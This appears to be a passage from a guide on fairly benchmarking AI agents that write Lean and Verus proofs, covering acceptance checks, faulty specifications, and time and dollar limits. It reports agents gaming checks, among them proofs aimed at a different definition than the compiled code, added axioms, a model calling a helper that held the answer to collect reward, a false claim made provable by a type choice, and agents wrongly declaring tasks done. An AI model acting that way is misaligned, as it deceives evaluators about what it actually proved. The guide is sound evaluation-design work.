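Fixed statements and an axiom list are enough when the agent writes only proofs, but not in Vero's code-and-proof mode, where the agent also writes the functions that the theorems are about. Comparator supports tasks with open definitions, but Lean FRO warns that agents can game many of them, for example by filling in a definition with a restatement of the question. Lean FRO says that another reviewer, possibly a human, must always check such solutions.

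Vero's grader has an extra layer in which fixed rules flag suspicious definitions and a language model judges most of the flagged ones. Ordinary testing is no substitute for this layer, as one submission during development showed. The submission was for a library that finds shortest paths. Its proofs were about one definition and its compiled program ran another, so the proofs were trivially true. Testing would not have revealed this, because the program was correct and its output matched the reference on 20,440 generated graphs. The grader now voids any attempt that separates the proved definition from the compiled one in this way.

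#### How strict the checker has to be

*AXLE* (2026) describes a cloud service that checks Lean proofs and deliberately leaves out protection against some rare attacks to run faster. That may suit a developer who checks thousands of drafts, but a comparison needs only one final check per attempt, so it can use slower, stricter tools.

The choice among those seems to matter little. *OEIS Open* (2026) graded Claude Opus 4.8's proofs of conjectures about integer sequences with SafeVerify, an older tool with the same purpose as Comparator, and then ran Comparator on the same submissions. Their verdicts differed on submissions to five of the 492 conjectures, and those five all had an unusual defect in their Lean statements. The verdicts also differed on two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected only because it ran out of resources. So the checker needs generous time and memory limits, or it may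 fail an agent for writing a long proof.

### How a weak check distorts a comparison

In an invented example, agents A and B each honestly prove 40 of 100 tasks. Of the other 60, A takes a shortcut on 30 and B on 5. An honest proof costs $2, a shortcut costs $0.50, and an attempt that fails after using its whole budget costs $5.

| Invented example | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, weak check | 70% | 45% |
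| Pass rate, full check | 40% | 40% |
| Cost per accepted task, weak check | $3.50 | $7.94 |
| Cost per accepted task, full check | $6.13 | $8.94 |

The weak check turns a tie into a 25-point lead for A and makes A look less than half as expensive. Most of the distortion is on the hard tier, because an agent has little reason to take a shortcut on a theorem it can easily prove. The full check corrects the pass rates, but A still looks cheaper because its shortcuts ended 30 attempts early. If A could run the full check during the attempt, it would see the rejection and keep working.

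Real agents differ in how often they fail such checks. Claude Opus 4.8 accounted for only 21 of Vero's 368 axiom rejections. It made no attempt at nearly all of the specifications it left unproved, so the low count doesn't show that it is less inclined to add axioms. Removing the axiom rule would still have raised the other configurations' scores more than Opus's.

No acceptance check catches a proof that the agent copied from the internet, because a copied proof is still valid. Silva and colleagues discarded a trial in which the agent had copied its proof this way.

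### Faulty tasks and the audit route

If a specification is false, only an agent that cheats can appear to prove it. The same problem exists in ordinary programming when a task's description and its tests conflict. Before an agent starts, *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) uses Lean to prove that such a conflict exists.

Suppose the bank's zero-balance rule used "and" where it needs "implies". The rule would require, for every identifier and every ledger, that the account does not exist *and* that creating it gives a balance of zero. No working bank satisfies this, because some accounts exist.

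Vero lets an agent report such a fault by submitting a machine-checked proof, which it can do in three forms:

1. The supplied implementation fails at least one of the specifications. This applies in proof-only mode, and the faulty bank rule is an example.
2. No implementation whatsoever satisfies a particular specification. The faulty bank rule does not qualify, because a useless bank that always reports "no such account" could satisfy it.
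3. Each specification in a group is satisfiable separately, but no implementation satisfies all of them. The faulty rule and a rule that accounts exist after their creation would form such a group.

The second and third forms are for code-and-proof mode. In that mode the agent may choose a different implementation, so a fault in the supplied one doesn't prove anything about the task.

While building the benchmark, Ye and colleagues used this method to find 38 faulty specifications in 9 of the 43 repositories, and repaired them all before the evaluation. In 18 cases the translation into Lean had changed the meaning, and in 17 the specification lacked a necessary condition. For example, three specifications required a proof that combining two bit strings preserves the length of the first, which is false if the second is shorter. Any one of the 38 faults would have made its repository impossible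 to solve fully in proof-only mode, so every honest agent would have failed about a fifth of the repositories.

Manual review had missed these faults. Opus found 33 of the 38 and Codex found 30, so using both added only five to Opus's total. Repairs need checking too. The first draft of a repair to four of the bit-string specifications was wrong, and the second auditor caught the error.

Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the audit route can detect specifications that are impossible to satisfy, but not satisfiable ones that are wrong or incomplete.

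#### Proved and resolved

A task counts as *resolved* if the agent either proved or refuted it, so the number of resolved tasks can be well above the number *proved*, as Aristotle's two scores on VERINA showed. Refuting a false statement deserves credit, but it doesn't verify any program. An evaluator should therefore report proofs, refutations and unresolved tasks separately.

A success rate also depends on which tasks are counted. Ganguly and colleagues report that EasyProver resolved 79.0% of CLEVER, but they counted only the 143 tasks that they could translate to their version of Lean. Out of all 161 tasks, the rate is 70.2%. Their table lists the 79.0% beside another system's 54.0%, which is the share of all 161 tasks that system proved.

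### What an audit of CLEVER found

CLEVER shows how far faulty specifications can distort a benchmark. Each of its 161 entries has an English description and a human-written reference specification. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters ran three agents on every entry: Claude Code with Opus 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.4, and OpenHands with Kimi K2.5. Instead of submitting a solution, the agents could report a fault and support it with an argument or counterexample.

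The audit found errors in 80 of the 161 reference specifications. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted all of these findings. In 48 cases, the specification expressed the idea incorrectly in Lean. The most common mistake, with 15 cases, was writing "and" instead of "implies", as in the bank example. In another 12, operators grouped in an unintended order. Four entries were impossible to solve for other reasons, two of them because a solution would have required settling an open conjecture. In 13 more, the description had a reasonable reading that differed from the reference.

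| Proved to meet the reference specification | All 161 entries | 78 sound entries |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 65.2% | 92.3% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 64.6% | 89.7% |
| OpenHands with Kimi K2.5 | 47.8% | 67.9% |

The ranking is the same in both columns, but the first suggests that a third of the benchmark is still too hard for the best agents, while the second shows that the benchmark is nearly saturated.

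Failed proofs revealed only about half of the flawed specifications. For most of the others, the agents wrote code and proved that it met the flawed specification. Claude Code produced 34 such proofs, Codex 33 and OpenHands 24. This was more common when the error weakened the specification. A benchmark that agents can solve may therefore still contain many mistakes, and Vero's audit route would miss many of them. Having agents write their own specifications from the English description and comparing these with the reference worked better in this study.

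### Fixed and agent-written specifications

If the evaluator fixes the specification in advance, grading is almost entirely mechanical, but the agent may still satisfy the specification in an unintended way. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that a model being trained on Dafny tasks earned full reward by calling a supplied helper function that already contained the answer.

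A milder case comes from Vero's repository for assigning workers to jobs at the lowest cost. The reference code uses a fast but intricate algorithm. Three of the four configurations replaced it with code that tries every possible assignment, which is far too slow for practical use but much easier to verify. All three proved all 19 specifications, up from 12 when they had to use the reference code. Ye and colleagues don't treat this as cheating, since the code is correct and no specification covered speed. An evaluator who cares about speed has to include it in the acceptance check.

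If the agent writes the specification, a proof can pass the checker without proving the intended claim. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, give an example in which a model had to formalise the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model declared x to be a natural number, and since no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, the false claim became provable.

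CLEVER grades an agent-written specification by requiring a proof that it is equivalent to the reference. With the simplest prompt, Claude Code wrote acceptable specifications for 147 of the 161 entries, but only 59 passed this test. The others usually failed because the reference was wrong or because both readings were defensible. The test can also accept unsatisfiable specifications, because any two specifications that no program can satisfy count as equivalent, whatever each was supposed to mean. Two of Claude Code's successes were of this kind. The figure of 147 is also imperfect because it relies on the agent's judgement, although the researchers inspected its work.

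The other way is to have a language model compare the specifications. *VeriBench* (Miranda, Daruru et al., 2026) gave agents Python programs and asked for a Lean version with tests, theorems and proofs. Every file that Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 produced passed Lean's type checker. But a file with `sorry` in place of a proof also passes, and Codex had fully proved only 23.7% of the theorems it stated, while Claude Code had proved 11.4%. The judge model scored how closely their theorems agreed with the human-curated reference on a scale from 0 to 1, giving Codex 0.102 and Claude Code 0.098. The highest score among the five systems was 0.156, for Gemini 3 Flash, which ran on a different set of tasks.

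These agreement scores are rough estimates. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same model that powered Claude Code, and Miranda and colleagues say they can't rule out bias from this. They also didn't calibrate that judge against human ratings. A different judge's scores had a correlation of 0.61 with human ratings, but the rank correlation was only about 0.38. The workshop abstract of *VeriBench* cites a correlation of 0.70, but the full paper reports that this figure can't be reproduced from the surviving files. Each system ran only once. An agent that states a correct but different set of theorems may also score poorly.

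The scores do support the broad conclusion that a file that passes the type checker often doesn't state the theorems its users would want. But the gap in agreement between Codex and Claude Code is 0.004, which is too small to rank them. Codex's lead in the share of theorems proved is larger and easier to verify, but it's hard to interpret because each agent chose its own theorems, and one may have chosen easier ones. A comparison of proving ability should therefore give every agent the same specifications, and test specification writing separately with human graders.

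### A checklist for published comparisons

- Did the final check use the evaluator's own copy of the statement, definitions and supplied code?
- Did the evaluator rebuild every submission in a clean environment, with the same checker and the same resource limits?
- Which axioms or assumptions did the check allow, and did the agents know the rules?
- If agents wrote code, who or what confirmed that the theorems are about the code that runs?
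- How many submissions did the check reject, for each agent and each reason?
- Did anyone look for false, contradictory or overly weak specifications, and could agents report them?
- Does the main score include refutations, and what is its denominator?
- If agents wrote the specifications, who judged them, and how well does that judge agree with people?

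## Setting an equal time limit

The acceptance check runs on the files as they stand when the budget runs out, so the evaluator has to decide how to measure the budget. The simplest way is a *wall-clock limit*, which stops every attempt after the same number of minutes in real time. Anyone can enforce it with a timer, whatever the agent does internally. It also measures how much each agent can prove while somebody waits, which is useful to know in practice.

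Agents can do different amounts of work in the same time, because the timer runs while the provider's servers generate text, Lean builds the project, and commands share a busy processor. A pass rate under a time limit therefore depends partly on the speed of these machines and services, as well as on how well the agent writes proofs.

### Where the minutes go

The audit of the CLEVER benchmark in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* included detailed timings. Its three agents worked in turns, where a turn is one response from the model plus any commands that the response triggers. These are the figures for the tasks that required proofs:

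| | Codex with GPT-5.4 | Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | OpenHands with Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median model time per turn | 6.9 s | 11.7 s | 26.6 s |
| Median turns per attempt | 36 | 27 | 83 |
| Median length of an attempt | 5.6 min | 6.7 min | 47 min |
| Share of time spent running tools | 20% | 20% | 6% |
| Time limit | 1 hour | 1 hour | 4 hours |
| Attempts that reached the limit | 0% | 2.8% | 9.6% |

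GPT-5.4 responded almost four times as fast as Kimi. Excluding tool time, one hour is enough for about 520 turns at GPT-5.4's speed, 310 at Claude's and 135 at Kimi's. The researchers gave Kimi four hours instead of one because its attempts took so much longer. That allowed about 540 turns, roughly as many as GPT-5.4 had. Kimi still came last, so the unequal time limits don't undermine the ranking.

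Kimi's speed depends partly on how the model is hosted. Claude and GPT-5.4 ran on their vendors' servers, while Kimi ran on a local cluster. A faster host could have shortened Kimi's turns without changing its output.

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found an even wider spread. It gave 15 models up to three hours for each of 77 computing tasks, such as repairing scientific software. The time per step ranged from 23 seconds for MiniMax M3 to 141 seconds for Tencent's Hunyuan hy4. Hy4 needed a median of 58 steps to solve a task, compared with 68 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it was so slow that it completed fewer than 80 steps in three hours. It came fourth, but would have come ninth with a one-hour limit.

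Agents can also get more done per minute by doing several things at once. EasyProver, for example, used more than 300 sub-agents on its hardest proofs. Ten sub-agents running throughout a 30-minute attempt do five hours of work in total. Some agents also overlap tasks without using sub-agents. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 26 long engineering tasks and found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol ran commands in the background while they kept working. The Claude models did this less often, and at the longer time limits they spent about half their time waiting for commands to finish. On a Lean project that takes minutes to build, this difference alone could make one agent score higher than another.

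Wall-clock time is a better measure than processor time for this comparison, although processor time would count parallel work in full. *Anytime Solver Evaluation with a Normalized Signed Primal Integral* (2026) considers both measures for optimisation programs that use different numbers of processor threads, and chooses wall-clock time because users want to know what solution they will have at a real deadline. For coding agents, processor time is also hard to measure because most of the computing happens on the provider's servers, where the evaluator can't see it. It is more useful to report how many sub-agents each configuration ran at once.

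The evaluator's own machines can also affect scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes internal experiments in which scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, differed by 6 percentage points between the setups with the most and the fewest computing resources. Many published rankings depend on smaller gaps. To avoid favouring one configuration, the evaluator can run them all on identical machines, with the same number of attempts on each machine. A provider may still be slow on a given day, so it's worth logging how long each model response took.

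Studies also differ in which time they count. *CheckerBench* (2026) counts model responses and tool execution, but not recorded waits for the model or computing resources, maintenance pauses or final grading. *TML-Bench* (2026) counts everything from the start of the run until the agent finishes, but also excludes grading. It treats an overrun as a timeout even if the agent has already produced a submission. For proofs, it seems better to grade whatever exists at the deadline, because a complete proof is valid even if the agent was still tidying it up.

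### Limits on tool calls

A limit on tool calls keeps the provider's speed and the load on the machine from affecting the score. Li and Wang used one in AutoSpec, giving most agents 100 calls per program. If a server is slow, the evaluator waits longer, but the agent can still make the same number of calls.

A limit on calls is a problem because calls differ enormously in size. One call might read ten lines of a file, while another runs a script that tries fifty tactics on the same goal. An agent that knows about the limit can pack more into each call. Reasoning between calls doesn't count toward the limit, which favours high effort settings, and the evaluator has to decide whether calls by sub-agents count. Agents also divide their work differently for reasons unrelated to ability. In the CLEVER audit, GPT-5.4's median attempt took nine more turns than Claude's but finished a minute sooner.

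Whether the limit is on time or on steps can decide which agent looks better. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, MiniMax M3 was the fastest model per step but needed a median of 218 steps for the tasks it solved, so a limit of 100 steps would have eliminated more than half of its successes. The same limit would have affected hy4 much less, because its median was 58 steps. But hy4 completes only about 25 steps in an hour, well short of that median.

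A time limit is better for someone choosing a tool to use under deadline, and a call limit is better for a researcher who doesn't want to penalise slow hosting. The evaluator can record both time and calls, whichever is the official limit. A call limit also needs a generous time limit as a backstop, because a single build may never finish.

### Vero's 90-minute limit

Vero's 43 repositories have between 9 and 203 specifications each. In code-and-proof mode, the agent also has to write a total of 743 functions across the repositories. Ye and colleagues gave each of their four configurations one attempt of up to 90 minutes at each repository in each mode, using Lean 4.29.1.

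The paper's appendix gives the harness versions and effort settings, but the paper does not describe the hardware. This makes the 90-minute limit hard to reproduce, because builds would take up more of that time on a slower machine.

| Configuration | Full solves, code-and-proof | Full solves, proof-only | Specifications passed, code-and-proof | Specifications passed, proof-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
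| Codex, GPT-5.5 xhigh | 27 | 25 | 87.3% | 85.8% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 8 | 10 | 59.5% | 72.8% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 medium | 2 | 6 | 65.0% | 60.2% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 5 | 2 | 2 | 47.0% | 45.7% |

Codex at xhigh effort leads in every column. In code-and-proof mode it solved 20 repositories that Opus did not, while Opus solved only one that Codex did not, a small library that sorts items by their dependencies. Second place is less clear because, in the same mode, Opus fully solved four times as many repositories as Codex at medium effort but passed fewer individual specifications. Ten repositories went unsolved by every configuration in both modes.

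Many of the failures involved long chains of lemmas. In the bank example, the zero-balance rule for a sorted ledger depends on one auxiliary lemma about insertion, so its chain has a depth of one. If that lemma needed another lemma, the depth would be two. Ye and colleagues measured the depth for each specification in the repositories that Codex at xhigh effort had fully solved in proof-only mode, then compared how the other seven combinations of configuration and mode did on them. Where the proof needed no lemmas, the others passed 83.9% of the specifications in code-and-proof mode and 80.1% in proof-only mode. At a depth of four or more, they passed 50.6% and 39.1%.

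A time limit probably hurts most on these deep specifications, since the agent has to prove the whole chain before it can finish the specification at the end. But long chains are also harder to think of, and these figures can't separate the two effects.

### Who ran out of time

The limit cut off 223 of the 344 attempts, or about 65%. It did not affect all the configurations in the same way.

Codex at xhigh effort completed most of its full solves in the first 45 of the 90 minutes, with 25 of 27 in code-and-proof mode and 23 of 25 in proof-only mode.

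Opus started its proofs later than Codex. Thirty minutes into a code-and-proof attempt, it had written a median of 195 lines of proof, compared with 883 for Codex at xhigh effort. It reached 811 lines only in the final half hour, and both Opus and Sonnet 5 were still adding proofs when time ran out. Of the 1,095 specifications Opus left unproved in this mode, it had not attempted 1,074. When the benchmark supplied the code, Opus could start on the proofs sooner and passed 360 more specifications, while Codex at xhigh effort passed 42 fewer. Much of the difference between Opus's two modes therefore seems to come from the delay before it started proving.

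These results support at least Codex's first place at 90 minutes. They also support it at 45 minutes, because Codex already had more full solves by then than Opus had at 90 minutes. The ranking at six hours is unknown. By the 90-minute limit, Codex's progress had nearly stopped, and only 6 of its 16 unfinished code-and-proof repositories were within five specifications of completion. Opus was still improving and was one specification short in two repositories.

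To catch up with Codex's 27, however, Opus would have to complete 19 more repositories, and more time may not be enough, because the specifications an agent leaves unattempted may be hard ones it has put off. In one repository, a smart contract for a piggy bank, all eight combinations of configuration and mode passed the same 17 specifications and failed the same 6. The 17 describe a single call to the contract, while the 6 describe every state that a sequence of calls can reach. Proving the 6 requires an invariant that none of the agents found. Ye and colleagues argue that if failures mainly depended on how much budget an agent had used, different configurations would have failed different specifications.

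That is a good argument for the piggy bank, but agents sometimes overcome such barriers. In an earlier round of tests, an agent failed 7 of the 79 specifications for a contract that records deposits, all because it lacked one lemma. In the published round, the same configuration found the missing idea and proved all 79. Only a longer run could show how many of Opus's 1,074 unattempted specifications it could have proved with more time.

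Extra time also does nothing for an agent that has already stopped. In Vero, 121 attempts ended before the limit but only 82 attempts were full solves, so at least 39 stopped early without finishing the repository. Li and colleagues checked the work whenever an agent declared it done, and sent it back if the check failed. On tasks it never solved, GPT-6 Astra declared itself finished 24 times on average. An evaluator can do the same for proofs, provided that every configuration gets the same treatment. Otherwise, a longer limit mainly benefits the agents that are less likely to stop early.

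### Plotting solves against time

The evaluator can record when each agent solved each task and plot the number of tasks solved against time, rather than debate whether 45 or 90 minutes is the fairer limit. This takes little extra work. During the attempt, a script saves a copy of the agent's files every few minutes. Afterwards, the evaluator runs the acceptance check on the copies and notes the time of the first one that passes. The check runs on another machine so that grading doesn't slow the agent down.

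In an invented example, two agents attempt six tasks with a limit of 90 minutes:

| Task (invented) | Agent A solved it at | Agent B solved it at |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 min | 12 min |
| 2 | 9 min | 25 min |
| 3 | 15 min | 40 min |
| 4 | 22 min | 58 min |
| 5 | not solved | 75 min |
| 6 | not solved | 85 min |

A's curve starts at zero, rises by one at minutes 4, 9, 15 and 22, and then stays flat at four. B's curve rises more slowly but keeps rising. At 30 minutes A leads by 4 to 2, at 60 minutes they are tied, and at 90 minutes B leads by 6 to 4. A single pass rate would show only one of these three results.

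Average solving times are a poor substitute for the curve. A's average is 12.5 minutes and B's is 49, but B's average includes two hard tasks that A never solved. On the four tasks that both solved, B averages 34 minutes, which is still slower than A but by a much smaller margin.

The ranking of real agents can change with the time limit. Cole and colleagues ran six models at limits from 1/128 of the full time up to the full time, which was 4 to 18 hours depending on the task. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points at every limit up to an eighth of the full time. The two were level at a quarter, and Fable led by 10 points at the full limit.

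Li and colleagues graded each attempt every 30 minutes and whenever the agent declared it was done, and found that 42% of all solves came after the first hour. They also plotted the same solves against the number of steps, which helps explain why some came late. Hy4 looks slow by the clock but efficient in steps, so its problem was mostly slow responses. DeepSeek V4 Pro also solved many tasks late, but it needed a median of 147 steps, so faster hosting would have helped it less.

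#### When agents know the limit

An agent may plan its work around the deadline, so a curve from a 90-minute run doesn't necessarily show what would have happened with a 45-minute limit. Cole and colleagues tested this by giving Claude Opus 5.5 the same tasks and tools and changing only the time limit they announced. With eight hours rather than four, its score rose by 14.3 points on an aircraft design task and by 7.1 points on forecasting storm surges. None of the runs reached its limit, and most of the eight-hour runs finished within four hours. With a four-hour limit, Opus stopped sooner, often after about an hour on the aircraft task. GLM-5.3 got the same score on that task with eight hours as with sixteen, so the effect depends on the model and can change the gap between two agents.

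Those tasks have no pass mark, and an aircraft design can always get better. A proof task has a natural end, so the announced limit may matter less there, though an agent could still give up sooner or plan less if it expects a short deadline. *CheckerBench* applies cutoffs of 10 to 50 minutes to finished runs, and rightly describes the results as retrospective completion curves rather than experiments with real deadlines. To test whether a real deadline changes the results, an evaluator can rerun a sample of tasks with a 45-minute limit and compare the result with the 45-minute point on the original curve. In both sets of runs, every agent should receive the same information about its deadline.

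### Choosing the limit from a pilot

Sometimes the purpose of the comparison determines the time limit. If a team needs proofs within an hour of each code change, it should test agents for an hour, even if their success rates are still rising steeply at that point. If the purpose doesn't determine a limit, the evaluator needs a pilot run to choose one.

The limit must at least leave comfortable room for the final build and check of a correct solution. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repaired faulty tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, raising resources that were too tight to at least 1.5 times what the known correct solution and its tests needed. For a proof task, that only guarantees that a finished proof can pass, and agents need much more because they build and revise many times.

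An evaluation with too short a time limit mostly measures how fast an agent gets started. In *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026), three coding agents wrote software tests. On average, 10.5% of their Java tests could run when the agents had 60 seconds, and 92.4% could when they had 600 seconds. The ten-minute limit in CLEVER's original evaluation would not cut off most proof attempts by some of today's agents. In the later audit, more than half of the attempts by GPT-5.4 and Claude ended within seven minutes. Kimi's median was 47 minutes, however, so the limit would have cut off at least half of its attempts.

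In the pilot, the evaluator runs a few tasks from each difficulty tier with a time limit several times longer than the planned one. The pilot should include at least one slow configuration, because extra time beyond a good limit adds few solves for the slowest agent as well as the fastest. If an evaluator had piloted Vero with only Codex at xhigh effort, nearly all the solves would have arrived within 45 minutes. The evaluator might then have set the limit there, when Opus's proofs were just starting to grow.

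The time limit can differ between tasks. Vero allowed 90 minutes both for a repository with 9 specifications (ten minutes each) and for one with 203 (27 seconds each). Longer limits for the harder tiers would be reasonable, as long as the evaluator sets them in advance and applies them to every configuration.

The share of attempts that reached the time limit shows how much the limit mattered. In Terminal-Bench 2.1, the repaired version of the benchmark, timeouts accounted for 68% of failed attempts in Claude Code and 18% in Google's Gemini CLI, although the two harnesses ran different models. When the shares differ this much, changing the limit is likely to change the ranking.

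Buchanan and colleagues tested this by extending the limits to as much as 32 times the original. With GPT-5.4, Codex had led Terminus-2, the benchmark's baseline harness, by about 20 percentage points, and most of that lead disappeared. With GPT-5.4 mini, the lead shrank from 30 points to 5. Most of Codex's advantage had come from speed. These were general command-line tasks, so the result doesn't carry over directly to proofs, but it shows how large the effect of a time limit can be.

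Few evaluators could extend Vero's limit 32-fold, to 48 hours per attempt, but a smaller test would still help. The evaluator could choose ten tasks at random from the hard tier before seeing any results, and run every configuration on them with four times the limit. In Vero, this would have meant giving Codex and Opus the missing six-hour run on a quarter of the repositories.

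## Setting an equal dollar limit

A dollar limit stops each attempt once its model calls have cost a set amount, such as $5. Unlike a time limit, it isn't used up by a slow server or a long Lean build, and it accounts for parallel work, since ten sub-agents running at once spend money roughly ten times as fast as one. Each agent has the same amount to spend, so the limit suits a team that wants to know how many proofs a given sum will buy.

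It does not equalise the work behind those proofs. Vendors charge by the *token*, a piece of text usually shorter than a word, and their rates differ enormously. At OpenAI's standard prices in late 2026, $5 buys these amounts of output, which includes the model's reasoning:

| Model | Price per million output tokens | Output tokens for $5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $50 | 100,000 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $10 | 500,000 |
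| GPT-6 Luna | $0.50 | 10,000,000 |

The $5 limit also covers the text that a model reads, and Luna's price for that is a twentieth of Sol's too. Luna can therefore read and write twenty times as much as Sol for the same money, but this may take hours longer.

### Vendors' prices become part of the score

OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% on July 30, 2026, according to its announcement, *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026). A limit of $5 per task would have bought five times as many Luna tokens after the cut as before it. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) mentions growing pressure from cheaper Chinese models, which is unrelated to how well Luna writes proofs. Some prices are also temporary. In August, GPT-5.6 Sol's output price fell from $30 to $20 per million tokens under a promotion that OpenAI promised only until November 21, according to a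 thread on its developer forum, *Sol now costs over 20% less*.

One model can have several prices on the same day. OpenAI sells GPT-6 Sol at half the standard rate on its cheapest tiers and at double the standard rate in Fast mode. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Fast mode is up to 2.5 times as fast. Fast mode would therefore help an agent under a time limit but halve the work it could do under a dollar limit.

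*Par for the Proof* (Rao, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) came close to measuring the effect of price alone. Its agent rewrites Lean proofs to make them shorter and quicker to check, and could spend up to $3 on each of 60 proofs. When the agent moved to OpenAI's half-price Flex tier, total spending stayed at about $170 and the average score rose from 86.96 to 87.99 out of 100. Repeat runs usually differ by no more than about half a point, so the gain is probably real, although each tier had only one run in this comparison.

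Cheap tokens don't guarantee a high score, because some models need more of them than others. Arnal and colleagues plotted how many of AutoformBench's mathematics tasks each model solved at every spending level up to $200. The two dominant models were DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose tokens are very cheap, and GPT-6 Astra, which needs few tokens, though they are expensive.

A low dollar limit can produce a ranking among models that would otherwise tie. On Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), a test of Lean proofs in mathematics, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 all score 100%. Sonnet costs $0.56 per problem, Opus $0.96 and Fable $2.70. A limit of $1 would probably cut off many of Fable's attempts and few of Sonnet's. A token limit would produce a different ranking, since Sonnet uses about 420,000 tokens per problem and Opus 262,000.

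Price matters much less when two configurations use the same model. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) describes cost and tokens as nearly equivalent under a single price list. In that case, a dollar limit mainly compares how efficiently the harnesses use tokens, and the differences can be large. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026), where the same rates applied to every configuration, Claude Code with a DeepSeek model used almost five times as many billed tokens per task as OpenCode with DeepSeek and scored worst of the nine configurations.

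An evaluator should publish the date, the service tier and the token counts along with the score. If a price later rises, anyone can use the token counts to work out which attempts would have exceeded the limit. If a price falls, the counts show that the solved tasks would still be within the limit, but not whether an attempt that ran out of money would have succeeded with more.

### How SeVerus builds its levels

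The most detailed evidence on dollar limits in program verification comes from SeVerus, which Silva and colleagues published in November 2026. SeVerus takes a Rust project already verified with Verus and removes parts of the proof. Every theorem or function at the top of the project's proofs becomes the target of a *quest*, a series of levels that provide progressively less of the original proof.

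One quest concerns the function `is_sorted`, which checks that a list of integers is in ascending order and that no value occurs more than twice. The code is simple, but the original proof uses 17 auxiliary lemmas. One is that if three neighbouring elements are equal, their value occurs at least three times. Another is that in a sorted list without three equal neighbours, no value occurs more than twice. Both depend on the lemma that the number of times a value occurs in two joined lists is the sum of its counts in each.

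SeVerus makes 24 levels from this proof:

- Level 1 keeps nearly everything, and the agent has to prove one missing lemma.
- Level 22 keeps the statements of the two lemmas about equal neighbours but removes their proofs. It removes the counting lemma completely.
- Level 23 also asks the agent to redo the proof of `is_sorted` itself.
- Level 24 leaves only the function and its specification. The agent has to come up with every lemma it needs.

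A higher level isn't always harder. On level 22 the agent has to prove the two lemmas exactly as originally stated, while on level 24 it can use easier ones. Silva and colleagues therefore tested whether success falls as the level rises.

Applying the method to six open-source projects produced 819 quests with 10,095 levels. Most quests have only a few levels, but the longest has 894. Its target is a proof that four controllers for Kubernetes, a system that manages clusters of computers, are safe and eventually reach a stable state.

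### Two experiments with a five-dollar limit

Silva and colleagues ran Codex with GPT-6 Sol and with GPT-6 Luna, and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Every attempt ended at $5 or after four hours, whichever came first. The task description told the agent to keep working until the environment stopped it.

The first experiment used the longest quest from each project. The researchers chose up to 35 evenly spaced levels in advance and gave each configuration one attempt at each, starting with the easiest. After four failures in a row, they skipped ahead to six levels spread over the rest of the quest. Skipping saved 160 attempts, and 40 of the 42 attempts after a skip failed, as expected. The 332 attempts cost $597.

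| Project (levels in its longest quest) | Highest level solved: Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vest (11) | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| IronKV (13) | 11 | 13 | 13 |
| PMemLog (35) | 29 | 35 | 35 |
| NRKernel (214) | 7 | 64 | 57 |
| TLA-RS (237) | 22 | 218 | 223 |
| Anvil (894) | 1 | 1 | 27 |
| Total cost | $333 | $218 | $46 |

With all six projects combined, each configuration succeeded less often and cost more as the level increased. Successful attempts also became more expensive, so the rise in cost isn't only due to failed attempts using up their $5. Sol and Luna each solved about 20 levels that Sonnet failed, and Sonnet solved none that either of them failed. This difference is very unlikely to be luck, according to McNemar's test for paired results.

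The second experiment covered 60 quests, ten from each project, and left out Sonnet. It looked for the highest level that an agent solves more often than not. Trying all 2,784 levels would have been too expensive, so the experiment used a binary search. The search started near the middle of a quest, and the agent made up to three attempts at that level. If most succeeded, the search moved to the middle of the upper half, and otherwise to the middle of the lower half. This takes at most 15 attempts for the 24 levels of `is_sorted` and 30 for a quest with 894. A majority of three can easily be wrong when the true success rate is close to one half.

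The score is the sum of these highest levels divided by the total number of levels, so quests with more levels count for more. For example, if an agent solved all 5 levels of one quest and the first 19 of 95 in another, its score would be 24%, whereas averaging the two quests equally would give 60%.

| Project | Levels in the sample | Quests solved to the last level: Sol | Luna | Weighted score: Sol | Luna |
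|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vest, IronKV and PMemLog | 307 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 100% | 100% |
| NRKernel | 968 | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 22% | 22% |
| TLA-RS | 528 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 67% | 65% |
| Anvil | 981 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 11% | 12% |
| All | 2,784 | 52 of 60 | 49 of 60 | 35% | 35% |

Sol solved every quest with fewer than 50 levels, and the eight it did not finish all have at least 86. Weighting every quest equally would give an average of 90% for Sol and 89% for Luna, so the benchmark can look nearly solved or mostly unsolved depending on the weights.

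The 35% score depends heavily on one quest. The 894-level Anvil quest supplies almost a third of all levels, and both agents got stuck on it before level 30. Without it, both would score about 50%. Levels within a quest also overlap heavily. Every level from 112 to 223 of the longest TLA-RS quest requires the same three difficult lemmas about Raft, a protocol that keeps copies of data consistent across computers. An agent that can prove these lemmas gains over a hundred levels at once. The tie between Sol and Luna is more robust than the 35% figure, because Sol got further on six quests, Luna got further on five, and they matched on the other 49.

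### What the limit did to Sol and Luna

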